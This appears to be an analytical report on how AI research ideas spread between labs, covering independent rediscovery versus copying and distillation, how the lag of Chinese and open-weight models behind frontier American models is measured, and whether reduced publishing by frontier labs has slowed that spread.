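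Anthropic claimed in a September report that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed selected customer requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, some people who thought they were judging a Chinese model were judging an American one. This would not affect tests that researchers ran on downloaded weights.

A lab accused of distillation may also have methods of its own. DeepSeek and Moonshot both published reinforcement-learning recipes in January 2025, and other groups have successfully built on DeepSeek's. A lab that has mastered a method can still copy a rival's answers to save time.

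Better defences may make it easier to judge what Chinese labs can do on their own. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. IBTimes UK says the restrictions reportedly drove Chinese labs to OpenAI's models instead. OpenAI strengthened its own safeguards in November. OpenAI says that in its internal tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If these defences hold and Chinese labs keep pace anyway, the case that they depend on American models will be much weaker.

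## How often do labs reach the same idea independently?

Two labs can release similar models without either having learned from the other. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed almost 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray described to the American patent office within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas took the list as a sign that inventions depend heavily on what people already know, so that once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was likely to combine them.

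In 1961 Robert Merton, another American sociologist, went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", a hypothesis quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises this as the view that when only one person makes a discovery, others would have made it if that person had not done so first. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently.

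One objection to such lists is that many of the people on them did not discover the same thing. The list of 1922 credits five people with the conservation of energy. Thomas Kuhn counted 12 in 1959, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference abstract from July 2026, counts 20 who grasped "essential parts" of the idea. Bowler and Morus (2020) point out that these people described their findings in different ways, and that the conserved quantity came to be called "energy" only rather late. The number of discoverers grows as the definition of the discovery gets looser, and this is also true in AI. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 count as the same discovery if it consists of rewarding right answers and letting the model reason at length, but not if it includes the exact formula for the advantage.

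### How common are multiples?

A list of coincidences does not show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, and 2.9 per cent of the proteins there had more than one independent discoverer. The rate among American patents was far lower, about 0.02 per cent.

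These averages mostly describe minor work. Researchers can often tell beforehand which results will matter, and many pursue the same ones. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will think of an idea and publish it, the odds are better than even that nobody will do so within 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody will is only 12 per cent. He thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Reinforcement learning for reasoning seemed to be one of these until OpenAI announced o1.

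*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched 40 million journal articles for multiples, which are independent discoveries of the same idea. It treated two breakthrough papers as equivalent if both had displaced the same older paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. Papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. The results supported Merton's view that breakthroughs come in multiples, but not his mathematical model, which assumes that discoverers arrive independently at a constant rate. With an average of one discoverer per idea, that model predicts five or more discoverers for only about one idea in 270. The actual distribution had a much longer tail, in which a few ideas had very many discoverers.

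Citations are a crude test of independence, though. Li and colleagues count the double helix as a multiple, proposed independently by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling and by James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results without her knowledge, so this case was partly a leak. The measure can also miss real multiples when one of the simultaneous papers cites the other, as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows. Li and colleagues also left out conference papers, which include much of the research on AI.

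### Why AI labs should often coincide

AI labs read the same literature, and this alone should lead them to similar ideas. Clancy describes how research diverges when researchers can't read each other's work. During the First World War, the share of citations going to enemy countries' papers fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. Soviet and American mathematicians' work diverged too. After the Cold War, Soviet work helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Chinese and American AI researchers, by contrast, could all read about STaR, GRPO and step-by-step reward models before o1 came out.

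The labs also use similar hardware and benchmarks. Alibaba and the FastMoE team, for example, both had to adapt mixture-of-experts to GPUs. Labs that test their models on the same competition problems see similar failures and can all tell when a change helps.

Many of the researchers had the same teachers. Zhilin Yang of Moonshot AI studied at Tsinghua under Jie Tang, whose group had close ties to Zhipu AI. He then did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he co-wrote the XLNet paper. Shared training can lead researchers to the same idea independently, but it also gives them friends at rival labs, which makes a leak more likely.

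Independent discovery is much more likely when many labs are working on the same problem. Suppose ten labs each have a 15 per cent chance of solving it within a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 80 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 46 per cent. With only two labs, the figures are 28 and 2 per cent. Outsiders rarely know how many labs tried. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that we usually hear only of the scientists who succeeded. A list of the labs that followed o1 similarly leaves out any that tried and gave up.

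### What Mark Chen's statement can establish

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's Mark Chen wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had built o1, so his statement is good evidence that the two methods overlapped. It was also generous to a competitor that OpenAI was accusing of training on output from OpenAI's models, although it reminded readers that OpenAI had been first.

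His statement is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek found the ideas independently. He was judging from DeepSeek's paper, which describes a method but can't show everything its developers had heard. He also wrote "some of the core ideas" without saying which ones. OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier, which showed DeepSeek that such a model was possible and what direction to take, so at most DeepSeek worked out the method and its details by itself. We can't tell from his statement whether DeepSeek would have built R1 if OpenAI had said nothing about o1.

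Chinese researchers and investors discussed the value of such knowledge at a private meeting on 26 January 2025. According to a summary translated in *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one view was that a follower can see "what the finish line looks like" and, from the first day, measure its progress against a result somebody else has already proven. Another was that followers need only a tenth of the compute, though this was an opinion, not a measurement. Participants also thought it was easier to catch up in reasoning than in other areas because model design had changed little.

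Chen's statement also revealed that OpenAI's method and R1's had important ideas in common. Labs could not have been sure of this from the R1 paper alone.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The race to predict protein shapes is a cleaner test of how far a team can get when it knows that a problem can be solved and roughly how. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a contest called CASP, teams predict shapes that other scientists have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a wide margin at the end of November 2020. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which came second, then set out to build something similar.

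Epoch AI lists what the academics knew about the design:

- AlphaFold 2 started from a table that lines up versions of the same protein from many species. Amino acids that tend to change together are often close together in the folded protein.
- It used attention to process this table.
- A single network went all the way from the table to the finished shape, so DeepMind could train all the parts together.
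- The last part was equivariant, which means that turning the protein in space turns the prediction with it. The network does not have to learn each orientation separately.

Baker's group did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or DeepMind's improvements to the training process. DeepMind published these details in its paper on 15 July 2021, the same day Baker's group published its own program, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that the group needed seven months to develop it.

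TM-score measures how closely a predicted protein structure matches the true one, and a perfect prediction scores 100. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 about 90.2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. RoseTTAFold thus fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

It is unclear whether AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold took more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold 2 and 1.4 × 10²¹ for RoseTTAFold, which Baker's group trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. For RoseTTAFold, Epoch assumes that the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed, and its estimate implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second. But the V100 has special units for matrix multiplication that can reach 125 trillion. If the group used those units and ran them at 30 per cent of that speed, RoseTTAFold took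 almost 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

A shortage of compute may explain part of the gap in quality if the lower figure is right, but the missing details probably mattered more if the higher one is. Either way, Baker's experienced group came most of the way to matching DeepMind's result in seven months, working from a rough description. This is only one case, and nobody knows how far the group would have got in that time without DeepMind's result. Nor can anyone know how long it would have needed to close the gap alone, because DeepMind published its method and code.

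### How to tell rediscovery from copying

The most useful evidence that a lab reached an idea independently is usually work it published before the other lab's announcement. Such work is evidence only for the ideas it contains. For example, DeepSeek's GRPO paper of February 2024 shows that DeepSeek did not get the algorithm from o1, but the paper does not mention very long chains of thought. Structural biologists have better records because they deposit their results before publication. Until 2013, the American patent office also examined who had invented something first, because that person got the patent. AI labs have dated code and training logs, but outsiders seldom see them.

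Shared arbitrary choices can reveal copying. Suppose a setting has ten equally plausible values and two labs use the same one. The chance of this is one in ten if they worked separately, but close to certain if one copied the other. If copying and independence seemed equally likely beforehand, the match raises the odds of copying to about 10 to 1, and a second match of this kind would raise them to about 100 to 1.

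A shared choice is good evidence of copying only if the choice was arbitrary. Two labs that both set the clipping limit in reinforcement learning to 0.2 may simply have used the common default. If both had used 10, as DeepSeek did for R1, that would be hard to explain as coincidence. Shared mistakes are good evidence for the same reason, but Merton warned that people sometimes make the same mistake independently. For example, several outsiders guessed that o1 relied on tree search, probably because they had read the same papers.

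Close release dates don't always show that two labs reached an idea independently. A lab that releases a newly pre-trained model a week after its rival can't have started in response to the rival's announcement, because pre-training takes longer than that. A short gap is weaker evidence for a reasoning model, which a lab can build quickly from a model it already has. A lab may also rush out a half-finished model when it hears that a rival is about to publish. The RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 papers appeared on the same day, even though the RoseTTAFold team had learned a good deal from DeepMind's earlier presentation of AlphaFold 2.

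It therefore helps to list which of the four grades of information the later team could have had at each date. Whether the team worked independently is an open question only for the grades it could not yet have had.

### R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published R1 and Kimi k1.5 on the same day, so neither can have worked from the other's paper. Their methods are very similar, but much of the similarity could have come from public sources. Moonshot could have read about DeepSeek's GRPO method 11 months earlier and studied the visible reasoning of DeepSeek's preview model for two months. But Moonshot left out one step of the GRPO formula, which is weak evidence that it worked out its own version.

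| Later work | Compared with | Signs of independence | Signs of influence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2 | Published before the group could read DeepMind's paper | The group knew the result and the general design | Learned the direction, worked out the details |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | GRPO predates o1 | OpenAI had announced the result and the direction | Own algorithm; the rest of the recipe probably its own |
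| Kimi k1.5 | o1 | OpenAI had not published a recipe | Moonshot cites OpenAI for the idea | Learned the direction; source of the recipe uncertain |
| Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Same release date, different formula | GRPO and the preview model were public | Parallel work from shared sources |

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it had planned to train on long chains of thought before September 2024, or whether it had private information about o1. The accusation that it trained on OpenAI's output is a separate issue. Google and Anthropic have not published how they built their first reasoning models, so we can't judge whether they reached the idea independently. It is also unclear whether Baidu independently arrived at ERNIE's method of hiding whole phrases during training in 2019, since Google had apparently tried something similar. Interviews could settle some of these cases, as one helped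 settle the case of DeepMind's Gopher.

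## How long is the delay, and how is it measured?

Labs seldom reveal when they started using a rival's method, so outsiders can rarely measure how long an idea took to spread. Most published figures instead measure how long a follower's model takes to match a leader's scores on a set of tests. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. They are an imperfect guide to how fast ideas spread, because a lab may know a method long before it has enough chips to match the leader, or may match some of the leader's scores through distillation alone.

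### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. It found that the leading open-weight models were about three months, or 7 points, behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

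To calculate the lag, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available on each day and looks for the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

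The starting date matters as much as the rule. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the index. That is slightly above GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released in November 2025. K2.6 could reasonably be described as eight months behind, counting from the release of GPT-5, or five months behind, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

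Epoch's average also includes the wait between releases. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every two months and is three months behind at release. The lag grows to five months by the next release, so the average is four. A study that measures the lag only on release days would report three.

Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the series also gives a rough idea of how far Chinese labs are behind American ones. Adding closed Chinese models would not have changed the result for K2.6, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max came out on the same day and scored slightly lower. The series is a poorer guide to China for 2023 and 2024, when Meta and Mistral made some of the best open-weight models. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought Chinese labs had not fallen far behind on the index, but it also quoted Jie Tang of Zhipu AI, who said the gap might be widening.

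### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government, runs its own tests and has found longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the probability of success is:

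p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93 per cent chance.

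DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The two sets of results differ mainly because they come from different tests. On a graduate-level science test and three maths tests, V4 Pro was at most 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. But it solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles in a partly private set from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent.

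CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test to make sure it was running the model properly. Its weighting is more debatable, because it weighted five fields equally and ARC-AGI-2 was the only listed test of abstract reasoning, so that test counted as much as all three maths tests together. CAISI also describes advancing American leadership in AI as part of its purpose, so results from other countries are a useful check.

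The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests of models from January to September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

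On AISI's 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders even when it came out. So V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on that test, outside AISI's headline range. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

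### Why estimates for the same model differ

Several groups compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general and cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks.

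| Who made the comparison | What it covers | Closest earlier model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |

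The two agencies agree on cyber skills when they use short tasks, which is reassuring. Zhipu AI's claim is less well supported. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. The six-month delay measured for GLM-5.2 does not show that China had caught up by two months since V4 Pro, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not include abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly.

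Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training for it, without improving the model as much on other work. Epoch thinks this is a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers may keep their questions secret by running a Chinese model through an outside hosting company, and a badly configured host can lower the model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers.

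Most estimates measure the delay from the date the leader released its model, which can be long after the leader first had it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch's index, came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

Labs also keep some of their best models from the public, and Epoch can't include a model that lacks enough public test results. CAISI had access to one such model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. An estimate that leaves out such models measures the lag behind the best model on general sale.

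### Readings since July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The agencies did not convert these results into a delay in months. Their overall estimate of K3's cyber skills was very uncertain because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

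In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. In September, it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Both lags are longer than the four months AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. The gap may have widened, but Epoch and AISI used different tests.

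The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported the opposite trend. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, the best Chinese model was within 3 per cent of the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with a gap of 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one 65.

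Converting a gap in scores into a delay requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores rise. DeepSeek was 2.3 points behind on LiveBench. That gap is a lag of six weeks if the leaders gain 20 points a year on the test, but 14 months if they gain only 2 points a year because they are close to the maximum.

Tom's Hardware also reports that in September Mozilla put the lag of open-weight models at three to six months. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American labs make distillation harder, but it does not explain how it arrived at that figure. It also treats Epoch's October estimate as a general gap, although the estimate covers only cyber skills.

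### How fast researchers cite new papers

Citations measure the spread of ideas more directly, but only for published ideas. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They found that the time a paper took to reach 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days to about 700.

Part of this fall may only reflect the growth of the field. Suppose one in every 1,000 new papers cites a particular paper, so it collects 25 citations after 25,000 new papers. If researchers publish 8,000 papers a year, this takes about 1,140 days. If they publish 13,000, it takes about 700, even though no researcher has learned of the work any sooner.

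Seven hundred days is also much longer than a rival lab needs to try an idea, because 25 groups must first read the paper, do new research and publish their results. DeepSeek, for example, released its first reasoning model 69 days after o1. Citation times are therefore more useful for comparing periods than for estimating how soon a well-funded lab will try an idea.

### The parts of a follower's delay

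A follower's delay, counted from the leader's release, has four parts:

delay = time until it learns of the result + time to work out the method + training run + testing and release

Epoch assumes three months for a training run. If testing and release take another month, a follower that receives the complete recipe on the day of the leader's release will be four months behind. If it learns only that the method works and needs three months of experiments to reconstruct it, the delay is seven months. If the recipe leaks three months before the leader's release, the delay is one month.

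Epoch measured a lag of four months, which is the same delay a follower would have if it got the whole recipe on release day. Chinese labs can be this close behind without knowing every American method by release day, because they don't wait for a rival's release to start training, and much of their progress comes from their own work and from older papers. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, don't need a new pre-training run. If the true lag is six to eight months, a follower that starts from scratch on release day has two to four months to work out the method.

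None of these figures includes the leader's head start before release. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended, so assuming training took three months, the head start was at least ten months. The last column of this table adds ten months to the delays in the examples above.

| What the follower learns | Months behind the leader's release | Months behind the leader's discovery |
|---|---|---|
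| The recipe, three months before release | 1 | 11 |
| The recipe, on release day | 4 | 14 |
| Only the result, on release day | 7 | 17 |

A leader can extend its real lead by holding a model back, without changing the lag measured between release dates. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as training ended in August 2022, a follower that needed four months after release to match it would have done so in December. Because OpenAI waited until March 2023, the same follower would have matched it in July. The lag by release date is four months in both cases, but waiting would have given OpenAI seven more months with the only model of that quality.

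## Has reduced publishing by frontier labs slowed the spread?

A leading lab can try to protect its lead by explaining less about the models it releases. The largest American labs have done this since early 2023. Their rivals have not fallen much further behind since then, but too much else has changed to conclude that secrecy has no effect.

### What the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI cut back most sharply on what it disclosed. Its GPT-3 paper had described the model's design and main settings, many of which EleutherAI copied. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and details of its design, the hardware, the amount of compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing both competition and safety.

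Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company withheld details of GPT-4 mainly to keep rivals from replicating it quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason as models grew more capable. He also said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely in the past, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

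Google changed its publishing rules at about the same time. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, had encouraged his staff to publish freely, and they had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. About three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he told them at a meeting that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading their papers, and that Google would now publish a finding only after turning it into a product. The Washington Post reported this, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, and Slashdot reproduced part of the story.

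In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had gone further. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the opening of the report, in which seven current and former research scientists described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They also said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind blocked some papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's. Nolan reports that DeepMind said in reply that it remained committed to publishing research.

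Anthropic said in early 2024 that it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) described Meta as the only large American company still working in the open. Fourteen months later, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report. Other labs could read the network's design from the weights but had no full account of how it was trained.

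The latest dispute is over what outsiders may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independence to the evaluators who test their models for risks, some of whom will work inside the labs. But two people told Reuters that both companies sought strict control over the evaluators' publications until at least 5 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies feared evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The proposals included having lab staff watch the evaluators and banning them from working at two labs at once.

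Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reviews and approves reports from new firms. OpenAI said it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports. One of the two sources thought Anthropic's position in some of the talks had shifted by 8 October.

### How far has publishing fallen?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI, adjusted for authorship, and found signs of a general decline between 2023 and 2024. The decline was steepest at Google DeepMind, whose figures include the rest of Google.

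| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 62 | 64 | 64 | 969 |
| Citations per paper | 131 | 278 | 196 | 72 |
| Citations in total | 8,127 | 17,709 | 12,584 | 69,453 |

DeepMind published about five times as many papers as the other three labs combined, so its publishing rules affect the total far more than OpenAI's do. But the total doesn't reflect how important each paper is, and one unpublished paper on how to train a leading model could matter more to a rival than a hundred others.

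Companies had also begun to withdraw from academic conferences before GPT-4. At five leading AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Relative to academic papers, the remaining industry papers document their experiments better than industry papers did earlier in the decade. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a fall in industry-funded papers after 2020 and suggests that companies were moving to cheaper and faster outlets. This move may explain part of the decline.

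John Ioannidis of Stanford University counted research papers from AI start-ups in a much-quoted study that had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in July 2026. Of 317 AI companies valued at over a billion dollars, 166 had never led a research paper, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The study covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, as 许 (2026) points out in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, although rotary embedding and Muon both first appeared in blog posts.

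The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI lost 14 points. However, the researchers had changed many of the questions for 2025. Much of the 2024 rise also came from a new procedure in which companies wrote reports for the index and disclosed facts they had not published before.

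The index is also a poor measure of how much rivals can learn from a lab. Only a few of its questions concern the training method or the network's design, while others cover water use, whistleblowers or government contracts. The index team's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) calls DeepSeek "quite opaque", although DeepSeek had published GRPO and most of the recipe for R1.

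The leading labs still publish a good deal. They release test results and reports on risks, and Google and OpenAI offer some open-weight models whose design anyone can study. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti in 2024 that large technology companies still produced many papers but were less likely to explain their most advanced models. Since then, frontier labs have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers also rarely release training code, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes. Rivals now usually learn what a new model can do, and sometimes the general approach behind it, but few details of how it was made.

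### Did rivals fall further behind after 2023?

Meta's two attempts to match OpenAI suggest that withholding recipes did not protect a lead, because the second attempt took less time. Meta took 23 months to produce a model comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in detail. OpenAI gave no such description of GPT-4 in March 2023, yet 16 months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and reported that its quality was comparable to GPT-4's.

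Broader comparisons do not show the gap growing much either. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to late 2025 and four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, which it finds has doubled faster for open models than for closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also describes a shrinking performance gap. Anthropic's best model led China's best by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026).

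Given these figures, secrecy is unlikely to have added a year or more to the typical lag. It could have had a smaller effect that the figures don't show, because followers also became much richer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with roughly a hundred times as much compute as its copy of GPT-3. Suppose a follower in 2020 received a complete recipe but needed 14 months to find money, chips and software, and three more to train. It would be 17 months behind. A follower in 2024 that already had chips and software might spend four months working out a secret method and three months training, which would put it seven months behind. The lag would have fallen by ten months even though secrecy had added four.

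Distillation has a similar effect, because it raises a follower's scores without teaching it the method. A follower may therefore be far behind in methods even when its scores are only slightly behind.

Chinese labs also published more as American labs published less. Grasso (2026) notes in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that the Chinese companies in the Ioannidis study publish more steadily than the American ones. A method therefore stays secret only until a lab willing to publish it works it out. OpenAI never released its training method for o1, but after DeepSeek published its own for R1, other labs could build a reasoning model without OpenAI's help.

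Stronger competition may also lead labs to publish less. After ChatGPT's success, many companies spent far more on language models, which made rivals faster and gave the leaders a stronger reason to keep secrets. If labs guard their methods most closely when rivals are catching up, secrecy will coincide with short lags even if each secret delays rivals by several months.

The period before 2023 is a poor baseline too. Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the earlier evidence consists mostly of a few models such as BERT and GPT-3. Both were unusual, since Google released BERT openly and hardly anyone could afford to copy GPT-3.

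The most serious problem is that the data leave out ideas that have stayed secret. Suppose a lab has ten secret methods. Rivals work out six of them after four months on average but need three years for the other four. After one year, an outsider sees only the first six and concludes that secrets last four months on average, when the true average is almost 17 months. R1's quick arrival after o1 is well documented, but nobody can write a similar account of a method that only one lab knows.

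### Do the missing details matter?

People who think secrecy works can point to good teams that struggled with incomplete information. David Baker's group knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but after seven months its own program was still clearly less accurate. ByteDance and Tsinghua had more information, because DeepSeek had published its R1 recipe in January 2025, but their first attempt still fell well short of DeepSeek's result. They had closed the gap by March, so the missing details delayed them by at most two months, though they would probably have needed longer without DeepSeek's paper.

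Small improvements can also add up. Suppose a lab has found five unpublished ways to save compute, each with a multiplier of only 1.15. None of them would look like a breakthrough, and a rival might never hear of them. If the five do not interfere with one another, their combined multiplier is about 2, so a rival that knows the main approach but none of these refinements needs about twice the compute for the same result. If methods across the field improve by a factor of three a year, that gap equals about seven and a half months of progress.

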